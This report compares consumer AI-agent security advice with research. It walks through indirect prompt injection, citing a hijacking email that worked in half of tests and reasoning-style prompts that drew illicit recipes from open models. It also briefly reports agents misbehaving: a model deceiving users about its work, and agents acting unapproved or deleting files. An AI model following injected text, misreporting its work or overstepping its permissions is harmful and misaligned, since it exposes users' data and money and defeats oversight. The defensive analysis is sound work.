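# How well popular AI security advice for consumers matches the research evidence

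## AI assistants, AI agents and how they are attacked

AI security advice for consumers is the guidance that governments, AI companies, security firms, journalists and influencers give the public on using AI tools without losing money, private data or control of an account. It covers which tool to install, what to type into it, which accounts to connect, what to let it do unattended and how much to trust its answers. Judging this advice requires knowing what the tools can do and how someone other than the user can make them do it.

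### Tools that answer and tools that act

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions and produces text or images, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini in ordinary use. An AI agent also takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web, sending email or buying things. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a message from a colleague. An assistant can help draft the reply, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out what its user would want to say and send the answer on its own.

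AI assistants and AI agents both run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. The model only produces text. In an agent, the software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or sending a message, and then feeds the result back to the model as more text. This loop can run many times during one task. A wrong answer from an assistant usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can complete a wrong action before anyone has checked it.

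Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks the user when it needs approval to send an email or make a purchase. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data and logins. Most of what it does is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

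OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with Dots on 29 September. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the Dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. At first only subscribers to more expensive plans could have one, but on 2 December Dots reached the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the examples of a Dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses,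 according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. Users install it themselves, give it instructions through messaging apps and extend it with "skills". Third-party skills are a type of add-on, as are browser extensions and plugins.

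A single product can be both an assistant and an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes how ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, lets ChatGPT use connected apps and a browser to repeat a task on a schedule or when an event occurs. Advice that fits a subscriber's use of ChatGPT as an assistant can therefore miss the risks that arise when the same person uses it as an agent.

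An agent is useful because of its connected accounts, which are the email, calendar, storage, shopping or other accounts that the user lets it read or act in. These accounts are also what an attacker would most like to reach. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) defines Dots partly by their connections, as always-on agents that work across the apps their user chooses to connect.

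### An indirect prompt injection, step by step

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text is in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email. The indirect form matters most to consumers because the attacker needs no access to the user's device, password or chat window, and may only have to send an email or post a review.

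OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) offers an everyday case, which runs roughly like this:

1. A user with a busy morning ahead asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. She has already connected her mailbox.
2. The agent opens the mailbox. Its software puts the text of the emails into the model's input, alongside the user's request.
3. One email comes from an attacker. It contains text meant for the agent, which directs it to find bank statements and share them with the sender.
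4. The model treats that text as part of the job. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the statements and sends them.

The agent used the permissions it already had to read the mailbox and reply. Ordinary security software looks for intruders and malicious programs, so it has difficulty with this attack, which involves no malware or stolen password.

The attacker's text need not look like an attack. Early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI agent that visited it. As models got better at ignoring such orders, attackers borrowed from social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers devised against ChatGPT in 2025, which worked in half of the tests. It reads like a routine office follow-up about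 a restructuring, with a short list of tasks, but partway through it claims that the recipient's AI assistant already has full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system.

### Why the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's

Developers try to make the model ignore instructions in emails, but the model has no firm boundary they can enforce. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with an older attack on websites.

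Many websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a badly built site passes it to the database, which runs it. On the surface, this is the same problem as prompt injection, because data is treated as an instruction. But SQL injection can be prevented with a "parameterised query", in which the site sends its command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database can never interpret the entry as a command.

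A language model's input can't be partitioned that way, because it is a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model's only operation is to predict the next one. The company's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all go into that sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. To the recruiter, that line is data, but the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

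Developers can make the mistake less common by training models to prioritize instructions from trusted sources, marking outside content so that it stands out from the user's request, and running detectors that look for injected text. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI has a similar view of "AI firewalls", programs that classify incoming text as safe or malicious before the agent sees it. It reports that they usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

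Some models can also mistake a user's text for their own reasoning. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think* describes experiments in which researchers wrote prompts in the style of a model's private reasoning. Several open-source models responded with recipes for illegal substances, which their rules would normally have led them to refuse. The experiments tested direct injection on only a few open models, so they don't show how Muse or a Dot would respond. They do support the NCSC's diagnosis, because the models could not reliably identify who had written each part of their input.

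David C concludes from that diagnosis that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges manipulates into using them on his behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fully repair this one, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

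OpenAI's wording is slightly softer than "never". The company calls prompt injection a "hard, open problem" and expects the work against it to be ongoing, like the work against traditional web scams, which nobody expects to end. It also sees more room for progress in the model itself. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human does, but acknowledges that such a model will not always be feasible or affordable for a given task.

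The two positions are compatible. The NCSC's argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed for language models as developers now build them, not how often attacks on a particular product succeed. That rate has to be measured, and it can fall a long way without reaching zero. Consumers therefore have reason to distrust any product or tip that claims to stop prompt injection outright. David C gives the same warning to companies shopping for defences.

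### Sources and sinks

If some attacks will always get through, it matters how much damage they can do. OpenAI analyses this with a scheme from conventional security engineering, in which an attacker needs both a *source*, meaning a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A typical source is a web page or an email from a stranger. Typical sinks are the ability to send information to a third party, follow a link or operate a tool. The attacker lacks one of the two if the agent reads hostile text but can do nothing harmful, or if it is powerful but reads only what its user types.

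OpenAI's own consumer examples sort quite well under the two headings:

| What the user asks for | Source | Sink | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday research | A comment or review on a listing | The recommendation, or card details within the agent's reach | A poor choice, or stolen card details |
| An apartment that meets given criteria | The listing itself | The recommendation | An apartment that suits the user less well |
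| Replies to the overnight email | The attacker's email | Searching the mailbox and sending messages | Bank statements in the attacker's hands |

The apartment case fits the scheme a little loosely, since the only "capability" involved is giving advice that the user believes. It still belongs in the table because the attack needs no connected account or agent, so it can work against an assistant that only searches the web.

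The scheme also shows that users have more control over sinks than over sources. Sources are hard to block because anyone can send an email, and an agent that reads no outside content is not much use for research. A Dot with its own email address will have one more source, open to anyone who learns the address. With sinks, users decide which accounts to connect and, in some products, what the agent may do in them. Muse users, for instance, choose whether it can only read their mail or also send it.

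David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He endorses a simple rule that came out of an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a model reading an email from a random correspondent should not be able to search the user's mailbox, because the user would not let that correspondent search it. The logic is sound, but applied strictly, the rule would forbid much of what people buy an agent for, including dealing with overnight email.

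Companies therefore look for something in between. OpenAI likens the agent to a customer-service clerk who can hand out refunds. The employer expects some callers to deceive the clerk, so a separate system caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar check, called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Muse has a second agent, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also pays with one-time card numbers to keep the real one hidden. These are the companies' own descriptions. They establish that the checks exist, but test results are needed to show how well they work.

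### Harm without prompt injection

Users can also come to harm in ways that involve no injected instruction, and defences against prompt injection do little about most of them.

- Criminals distribute malware as AI tools and add-ons, among them the malicious OpenClaw skills that Fadilpašić (2026) described in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, which included two infostealers (programs that copy passwords and other private data) for Apple's macOS.
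- A thief who gets into a user's AI account can read the saved conversations and may be able to use whatever accounts the user has connected to it.
- Conversations that a user took to be private can reach other people through a data breach or a careless sharing setting.
- An assistant can give a false answer with no attacker involved, or pass on a falsehood that somebody planted on the web for it to find.
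- An agent can blunder unprompted or misreport its own work: OpenAI scrapped one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, and launched Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead.

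## What governments, vendors and influencers tell consumers

Consumers hear about these risks from public bodies, the companies that make the tools, journalists and online personalities. Nobody keeps a register of all this advice, so this section uses an illustrative sample of English-language documents, mostly from 2026, with several examples from each kind of adviser. The sample can show which tips recur and where advisers disagree, but not how often an ordinary user sees them.

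### Public bodies

Some of the most detailed government guidance on AI agents is for organisations. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, usually listed under the Australian Signals Directorate. It is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies tell these readers never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also discuss prompt injection, giving the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Most of their recommendations concern how to design, develop, deploy and operate an agent, so they offer little to a household that has connected its Gmail to one.

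Singapore addressed individuals in the same month, though probably not typical ones. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had prepared a case study on OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of other government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) summarizes the case study's main recommendation, which is to run several narrow agents instead of a single "all-powerful" one.

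Two weeks later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore based its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) on the case study. In a separate list for individuals, which is aimed at hobbyists, the agency recommends keeping OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, running it from an account without administrator rights, installing skills only from trusted sources, and regularly replacing the keys and tokens it uses to log in to other services. The agency includes malicious skills and "memory poisoning" (planting hostile material in an agent's memory) among the risks, but doesn't name prompt injection.

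On 28 July the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and IMDA issued an advisory for a much wider public, *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*. It has three parts:

- Safeguard your information. Users should not tell an AI tool their full name, address, identity card number, or financial or medical records, and should be wary of unofficial apps and browser extensions that ask for more permissions than they need.
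- Verify what the tool produces, against government websites or, for health and legal questions, with a professional.
- Keep healthy boundaries, which means not letting a chatbot replace friends or one's own thinking.

In all three parts of their advice, the agencies assume the danger comes from what the user types or believes. They do not discuss prompt injection or what could happen if the tool had access to the user's mailbox.

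The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a short notice on 11 August, a day after a news report about a gym-booking system. An AI agent had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved either step, and the agent could not undo the removal. The Directorate treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole that goes against what its user meant. It tells individuals to restrict agents to "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks" and to review, approve and monitor the agents' actions. The wording is almost the same as in the May guidance, which was written for operators of critical infrastructure. The notice describes no attacker and does not mention hidden instructions.

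Singapore returned to the subject on 6 November, after Meta had launched Muse there. This time the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, IMDA and the Government Technology Agency wrote specifically about personal agents. Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, gives the fullest account. The advisory has five steps:

1. Limit what the agent can access. Users should connect only the accounts it needs, perhaps starting with a secondary email account, and avoid connecting banking, government and healthcare accounts. They should not share card details, passwords or one-time passwords. Because an agent connected to an inbox may be able to read one-time passwords that arrive there, users could have them sent to a separate address.
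2. Keep control of important actions. Users should start with read-only permissions, prefer one-time approval to "always allow", and set limits in the settings of the agent and of the connected services, because the agent may not follow instructions in the chat consistently.
3. Find out what the provider and its partners store, for how long, and whether they use it for training or advertising.
4. Guard against malicious actors, who may hide instructions in websites, emails, calendar invitations, documents or images. Users should monitor the agent while it browses, and download it and its add-ons only from trusted sources.
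5. Consider other people. According to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), this includes disclosing when an agent has written or sent a message, and not telling it to get round paywalls or login requirements.

The focus of Singapore's advice for the general public shifted from what to type in July to what to connect in November. The government already knew about agents before July, since it had advised individuals on OpenClaw in May. The advice probably changed because agents had moved from software that enthusiasts installed themselves to an app that anyone could download.

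Not all other bodies have done the same. Get Safe Online, a British not-for-profit supported by police and banks, published the leaflet *Using AI safely and responsibly* in May 2026. It tells the public to keep personal and financial details out of AI tools, check answers against other sources and watch for AI-assisted scams, but doesn't mention agents. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely*, an undated Australian guide by Yaya Lu and Alistair Reid, is longer and more practical. It suggests checking which AI features are on by default, using temporary chats and not asking a chatbot to check its own facts, but it doesn't cover prompt injection either.

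The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man has two undated pages covering AI assistants and agents. On the page for everyday users, the Centre advises them to give an AI tool only what they would be willing to make public, and suggests replacing names and account numbers with placeholders. It also includes a short note on prompt injection, which it considers most serious when the AI is connected to files or tools. On the agents page, it lists people with connected email, calendars, storage, shopping or smart homes as being at risk, but most of the controls it recommends are for employers, such as training staff, keeping an inventory of plugins and logging tool calls. Individual readers have to work out which of these measures they could take at home.

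### Vendors

In its explanation of prompt injection, OpenAI advises users to limit an agent's access to what the task needs, review actions before confirming them, give explicit instructions and keep up with safety advice. To limit access, for example, someone using an agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to research a holiday can leave it logged out of her accounts. The company acknowledges that these steps may not prevent every injection. On its *ChatGPT agent* page, it also advises users to monitor what the agent does.

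Anthropic's advice is stricter than OpenAI's. Its guide *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers a browser extension that lets its model Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. Anthropic advises users to begin with sites they trust, avoid content posted by strangers, write specific prompts, and keep a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also tells them to stop Claude if it suddenly changes the subject or opens an unexpected site. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage investments, handle contracts, process health information, open work accounts with sensitive data, or interact with sites that contain other people's personal information.

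Read literally, that last item rules out nearly every mailbox and social network. Yet in its announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic explains prompt injection using the example of a user who has asked Claude to draft replies to her email, so the company evidently expects people to do this.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a feature that shops, books and fills in forms across the web. Google calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk, and asks users to be especially watchful when Gemini is signed in to financial, legal or medical sites. According to the same page, subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan can run up to 200 multi-step tasks a day, several at once, which is more than anyone could watch closely.

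Meta and Perplexity give much of their guidance through settings. Users of Meta's agent, Muse, can choose between read and write access and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows its assistant's steps as it works, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. A copy of the help page *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions*, hosted outside Perplexity's site, lists three settings for each website: full control, read only and no access.

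### Popular advisers

Kurt Knutsson writes a consumer technology newsletter as "CyberGuy". Around the end of 2025 Knutsson, in *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, gave readers seven steps for using AI browsers:

1. Limit what the browser can access.
2. Require confirmation for every sensitive action.
3. Use a password manager.
4. Run strong antivirus software.
5. Avoid broad or open-ended instructions.
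6. Treat the actions an AI proposes as drafts, and review them before approving.
7. Keep the browser, AI tools and operating system up to date.

He ends by suggesting that readers wait for the technology to mature. Apart from the password manager and antivirus software, the steps are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic tell their users.

News coverage tends to be blunter. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (Megan Cerullo, October 2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love to hand over his administrative chores. But he doesn't trust Muse, Dots or any other commercial agent with his email, banking details or health records, because he thinks companies rushed these agents to market without enough security. The gadget site Techlicious is more permissive, advising readers who want to try Muse to start with the free tier and check the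 permissions before connecting anything tied to money.

Some popular advice varies with the reader's level of risk. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist* tells journalists to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. It says readers at lower risk may use an agent if it follows good industry practice and its maker is open about how it handles prompt injection. Most of the other documents give the same advice to a reporter with confidential sources and to someone planning a holiday.

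Videos and social media posts are harder to sample, and the most widely shared ones may contain no explicit advice. Axios mentions a viral X post in which Summer Yue, a Meta employee, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac, but gave no explicit advice. Broadcasters also make explainers. *Managing the risks of letting a personal AI agent into your life* (Ng, 2026), a video for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, covers prompt injection, data leaks and unintended actions.

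### Who says what

The table shows how the documents that list tips cover eleven recurring pieces of advice. "Partly" means that the adviser gives a weaker or narrower version, or one meant mainly for organisations, and a dash means that the adviser doesn't mention it. The Isle of Man column combines its two pages, and the OpenAI column its tips and its page on ChatGPT agent.

| Advice | Singapore, July | Singapore, Nov. | Australia, Aug. | Isle of Man | Get Safe Online | Gradient Institute | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Knutsson |
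|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get tools and add-ons from trusted sources | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Keep sensitive information out of the chat | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Check how the provider stores and uses your data | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Give access only to what the task needs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
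| Keep agents away from banking, health and similar accounts | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Beware of instructions hidden in web pages and emails | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give narrow, specific instructions | – | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Review important actions before they happen | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
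| Watch the agent while it works | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Know how to stop the agent and cut off its access | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | – |
| Check answers against another source | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |

Limiting access is the most common tip, and only Get Safe Online omits it entirely. The rest of the advice splits fairly cleanly between documents about chatbots and documents about agents. Singapore's July advisory, Get Safe Online and the Gradient Institute all tell people to be careful what they type and to check the answers they get, but don't mention hidden instructions. The vendors' pages cover hidden instructions but mostly leave out the other two tips. This is partly because the documents have different purposes, and a help page for a browser agent has no particular reason to explain how to check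 a medical answer. But someone who uses ChatGPT as both a chatbot and an agent needs both sets of advice, and could easily have read only one.

It is more surprising that the vendors and Knutsson don't advise consumers on where to get tools and add-ons, because criminals often disguise malware as AI software. People who read a vendor's help page have usually installed the product already, but they can still add a third-party extension or skill later.

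Advisers on the same subject sometimes disagree about what matters most. Google puts monitoring first, while the Singaporean agencies say "the best protection is to limit what your agent can see or do." The choice affects where users should put their effort, because limiting access takes some work once, while monitoring takes attention throughout every task.

Advice also differs on how to instruct an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Knutsson all recommend specific instructions. OpenAI and Knutsson argue that a vague request makes it easier for an attacker's text to redirect the agent, while Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude may do something its user did not intend. The Singaporean agencies think users should specify when the agent must ask permission, but warn them not to rely on chat instructions alone. That warning is compatible with the others' advice if users write precise requests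 to make mistakes less likely and rely on settings to limit what the agent can do.

Sources disagree about how many actions should need the user's approval. Singapore recommends one-time approval for actions with significant consequences, and Knutsson wants confirmation of every sensitive action. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them. Anthropic has reduced approvals further. By default, Claude in Chrome now approves actions it classifies as safe, and users who want to review each action have to change a setting.

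### What the advisers stand to gain or lose

Security agencies have a reason to err on the side of caution, because they have to answer for harm but seldom for lost benefits. An agency that says connecting a mailbox is fine can expect criticism if criminals then empty people's accounts. It won't hear from someone who followed stricter advice and missed a refund that an agent would have found. The Australian notice may be an example of this caution. It allows only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which appears to exclude managing an ordinary inbox, one of the main things people want an agent for.

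None of the public bodies in the sample estimates what a person would lose by following its advice. They acknowledge AI's benefits in general terms, and Singapore's November advisory calls agents very useful. The Gradient Institute comes closest to treating avoidance as a loss, since it tells readers not to reject AI before exploring how to use it, in case they miss something worth learning.

Vendors want people to use their products, and an agent is of little use without connected accounts. SiliconANGLE points out that Muse needs access to email and other services to do its work, and that Meta is asking for far more information than Facebook or Instagram can access. Meta also hopes to earn a share of the purchases Muse makes. OpenAI's help centre explains how to connect financial accounts to ChatGPT in the United States so that it can review spending, balances and subscriptions. Singapore's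 agencies advise against giving an agent access to a bank account at all.

OpenAI's offer is more limited than giving an agent control of a bank account. It connects the accounts through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, and users can disconnect them at any time, though OpenAI may take 30 days to delete the data, according to Tom's Guide's *What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI?*. Still, the company's offer and a government's advice differ on whether consumers should let AI see their finances.

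The vendors' safety pages have some value despite the companies' commercial interest. Anthropic's list of things to avoid is about as cautious as any government's advice, and both Anthropic and Google acknowledge that their safeguards can fail. The companies know their products better than outsiders do, and a public failure would hurt them. But frank warnings also have a legal and commercial use. Google tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases, and Anthropic tells users something similar about Claude. A long list of discouraged uses may therefore protect the company even if few customers follow it. Singapore's agencies, which have no product to defend, also tell users that they remain responsible and may be liable.

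Popular advisers may earn money from what they recommend. Knutsson's page carries a notice that its links may earn a commission. Of his seven steps, only the two that are not specific to AI include discount offers, which are for his top picks, NordPass for passwords and TotalAV for antivirus. A password manager is useful for other reasons, and antivirus software can catch a malicious download, but neither stops an agent that misuses access its owner gave it. Readers may not notice this, because he presents all seven steps as ways to reduce the risk of AI browsers.

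*I asked a cybersecurity expert how to shop more safely with AI*, a November 2026 Tom's Guide article for holiday shoppers, has a similar commission notice at the top. Such a notice discloses a possible conflict of interest but is not evidence that the advice is bad. Popular advisers also compete for attention, which rewards alarming headlines. Knutsson's headline calls prompt attacks "unsolvable", but his article says, more carefully, that readers can significantly limit the attacks' impact.

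### Research on security advice in online videos

In *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube* (2022), Akgul, Roberts, Namara and colleagues studied ads that YouTubers read out for virtual private networks, services that route a user's internet traffic through another company's servers. Starting from a random sample of 1.4% of YouTube, they found 243 videos with such ads, with 63 million views in total. Many of the ads made broad promises of security, and some exaggerated what the product could do. The researchers worried that the ads would mislead viewers about which threats they faced and what would stop them. Knutsson's antivirus step raises the same concern, though it appears in a seven-step article rather than a sponsored video segment.

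Some TikTok creators also give advice that makes other people less safe. For *Anti-Privacy and Anti-Security Advice on TikTok* (2022), Wei, Zeng, Kohno and Roesner collected 98 videos that explained how to use technology to monitor or control a partner or a child. Because they searched for such videos, their sample can't be used to estimate what share of TikTok's security advice is harmful.

Both studies predate consumer AI agents. No systematic study of influencers' advice on AI security appears to exist, so nobody knows how often popular videos mention prompt injection, how accurate they are, or whether sponsored ones differ from the rest.

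## How to test a piece of security advice

Without systematic studies to rely on, anyone deciding whether to follow a tip has to examine the tip itself. Five questions, asked in this order, cover most of what matters:

1. What threat does the adviser have in mind, and for whom? "Be careful with AI" names no threat. "A stranger's email could make your agent forward your bank statements" names one, and it concerns only people who have connected a mailbox.
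2. Does the recommended action block that threat? Antivirus software, for instance, doesn't stop prompt injection.
3. What is the base rate, meaning how often does the attack or loss occur among ordinary users before anyone follows the advice? A researcher who makes an attack work in a laboratory has shown that it is possible, but not how many people it will hurt.
4. What does the action cost? Money, time and attention all count, and so does whatever the user goes without, such as a refund that an agent would have found.
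5. Can an ordinary person do it, and tell that it worked? Someone who wrongly believes a setting is off may take risks that he would otherwise avoid.

If the answer to the second question is no, there is no need to go further, because even a free precaution is pointless against a threat it doesn't affect. Otherwise, the answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- *Well supported* advice blocks a documented route of harm at a cost in proportion to it.
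- *Overcautious* advice costs the user more than the harm it can be shown to prevent.
- *Incomplete* advice helps, but leaves open a documented route of harm that its reader would think closed.
- *Unsupported* advice has no evidence behind it of protection against the stated threat.

The verdict on a tip can depend on who follows it. Keeping agents off any device with sensitive files could be well supported for a reporter with confidential sources and overcautious for someone planning a holiday. An unsupported tip may still be useful, since better evidence may turn up later. A tip that covers only one threat isn't incomplete if the adviser states that limit.

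### Why expert opinion is not enough

A simpler method is to ask security experts which advice works. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*. They collected pages using search queries written by 50 people and recommendations from security researchers, IT staff and librarians. Of the 1,264 documents they found about online security and privacy, 614 contained advice for ordinary users. These documents gave 374 distinct pieces of advice, such as "use a password manager". In 2019, they had 41 security professionals judge whether the advice worked, and 1,586 people in the United States rate how hard it would be to follow or take tests of how well they understood the documents.

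The experts considered 89% of the advice effective and placed 118 pieces among their top five recommendations. That number may be high partly because each expert rated only 38 pieces on average and so couldn't compare all 374 before choosing. Ordinary users were no more selective. They placed 146 pieces in their top three, and their priorities had little or no correlation with the experts'.

The effectiveness ratings are also opinions, and some were out of date. Three experts rated each piece of advice. All three who rated the advice to change passwords only if they are compromised called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a user's risk by 30%. The US standards agency NIST had already dropped its support for routine password changes. A survey of experts on AI agents would probably be even less reliable, because those experts have had much less time to see which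 precautions matter.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) offers an explanation for why experts rule out so little. To refute a claim of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure", someone would have to find a person who skips X and is secure. But being secure includes not being attacked in the future, which nobody can observe. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of stricter rules could still reply that the attack hasn't happened yet. The list of precautions only grows, because a successful attack can show that people need more protection but no observation can show that they need less.

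The weaker claim that X "improves security" is nearly as hard to refute. Suppose a study finds that people who do X suffer as many losses as people who don't. Herley lists three ways to explain that away:

- X may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails. Passengers on a ship without lifeboats have the same voyage as anyone else unless it sinks.
- Attackers may not have discovered the weakness yet, or may have a cheaper way in for now.
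- The attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of people for several years.

Any of these explanations can be correct, so a lack of evidence for a precaution doesn't prove it worthless. Herley acknowledges that even the password rules he criticizes may have some value.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. "Use a separate browser profile to stay safe" can't be tested until it is restated as a specific prediction, such as "If an agent encounters hidden instructions while using a profile that has never been logged in to your bank, it can't use your bank login." A researcher can test that prediction by building a hostile page and seeing what happens. Experiments like this can answer the second question in the test, but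 the third needs data on real users.

### Weighing cost against harm

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally. Everyone who follows a tip spends time on it every day, but only those who would have become victims benefit. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

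He applied the same arithmetic to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals use fake sites to steal passwords. Using an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and assuming that each victim lost ten hours, he calculated an average loss of 2.22 minutes per user per year. Someone who spent one minute a day reading web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. He also estimated annual US phishing losses at $60 million, which was 33 cents per online adult, or about 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage.

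These calculations depend on rough inputs. The minute a day is an assumption, though even a tenfold error in the number of victims wouldn't make spending that minute worthwhile. A more serious problem is that Herley measured harm among people who were already taking some precautions. His figures are a fair guide to whether users should do more, but they may understate the value of what users already do. He says the paper doesn't encourage anyone to ignore security advice.

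The underlying rule can be written as a short formula. A piece of advice pays for itself if

p × L × e > c

where *p* is the yearly chance of a loss, *L* is the size of the loss, *e* is the share of such losses that the advice prevents, and *c* is the yearly cost of following it. Herley compares the cost with the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm, which comes to the same thing, because the reduction in risk is *p* × *e*.

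Suppose a user follows the advice to approve an agent's actions before it takes them. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, each approval takes 15 seconds, the user values their time at $20 an hour, a typical loss is $1,000, and approvals prevent half of losses.

| | Approve every action | Approve payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 10 a day | 2 a week |
| Time per year | About 15 hours | 26 minutes |
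| Cost per year (*c*) | $304 | $8.67 |
| Yearly chance of loss above which it pays (*p*) | 61% | 1.7% |

In the first case, the advice prevents $500 of harm for each loss that would have occurred, so it is worth following only if *p* exceeds 304 ÷ 500, or 61%. That would be true only for someone who expected to lose $1,000 in most years. In the second case, *p* need only exceed 8.67 ÷ 500, or 1.7%. Checking whether the real chance exceeds 1.7% requires measured base rates.

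The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If a typical loss were $10,000, approving every action would break even at a 6.1% yearly chance of loss. Approvals may prevent less than the assumed half of losses under either policy, since people who approve ten actions a day may stop reading them, and approving payments does not stop an agent from leaking private email. If approving payments prevented only a quarter of all losses, its threshold would double to about 3.5%.

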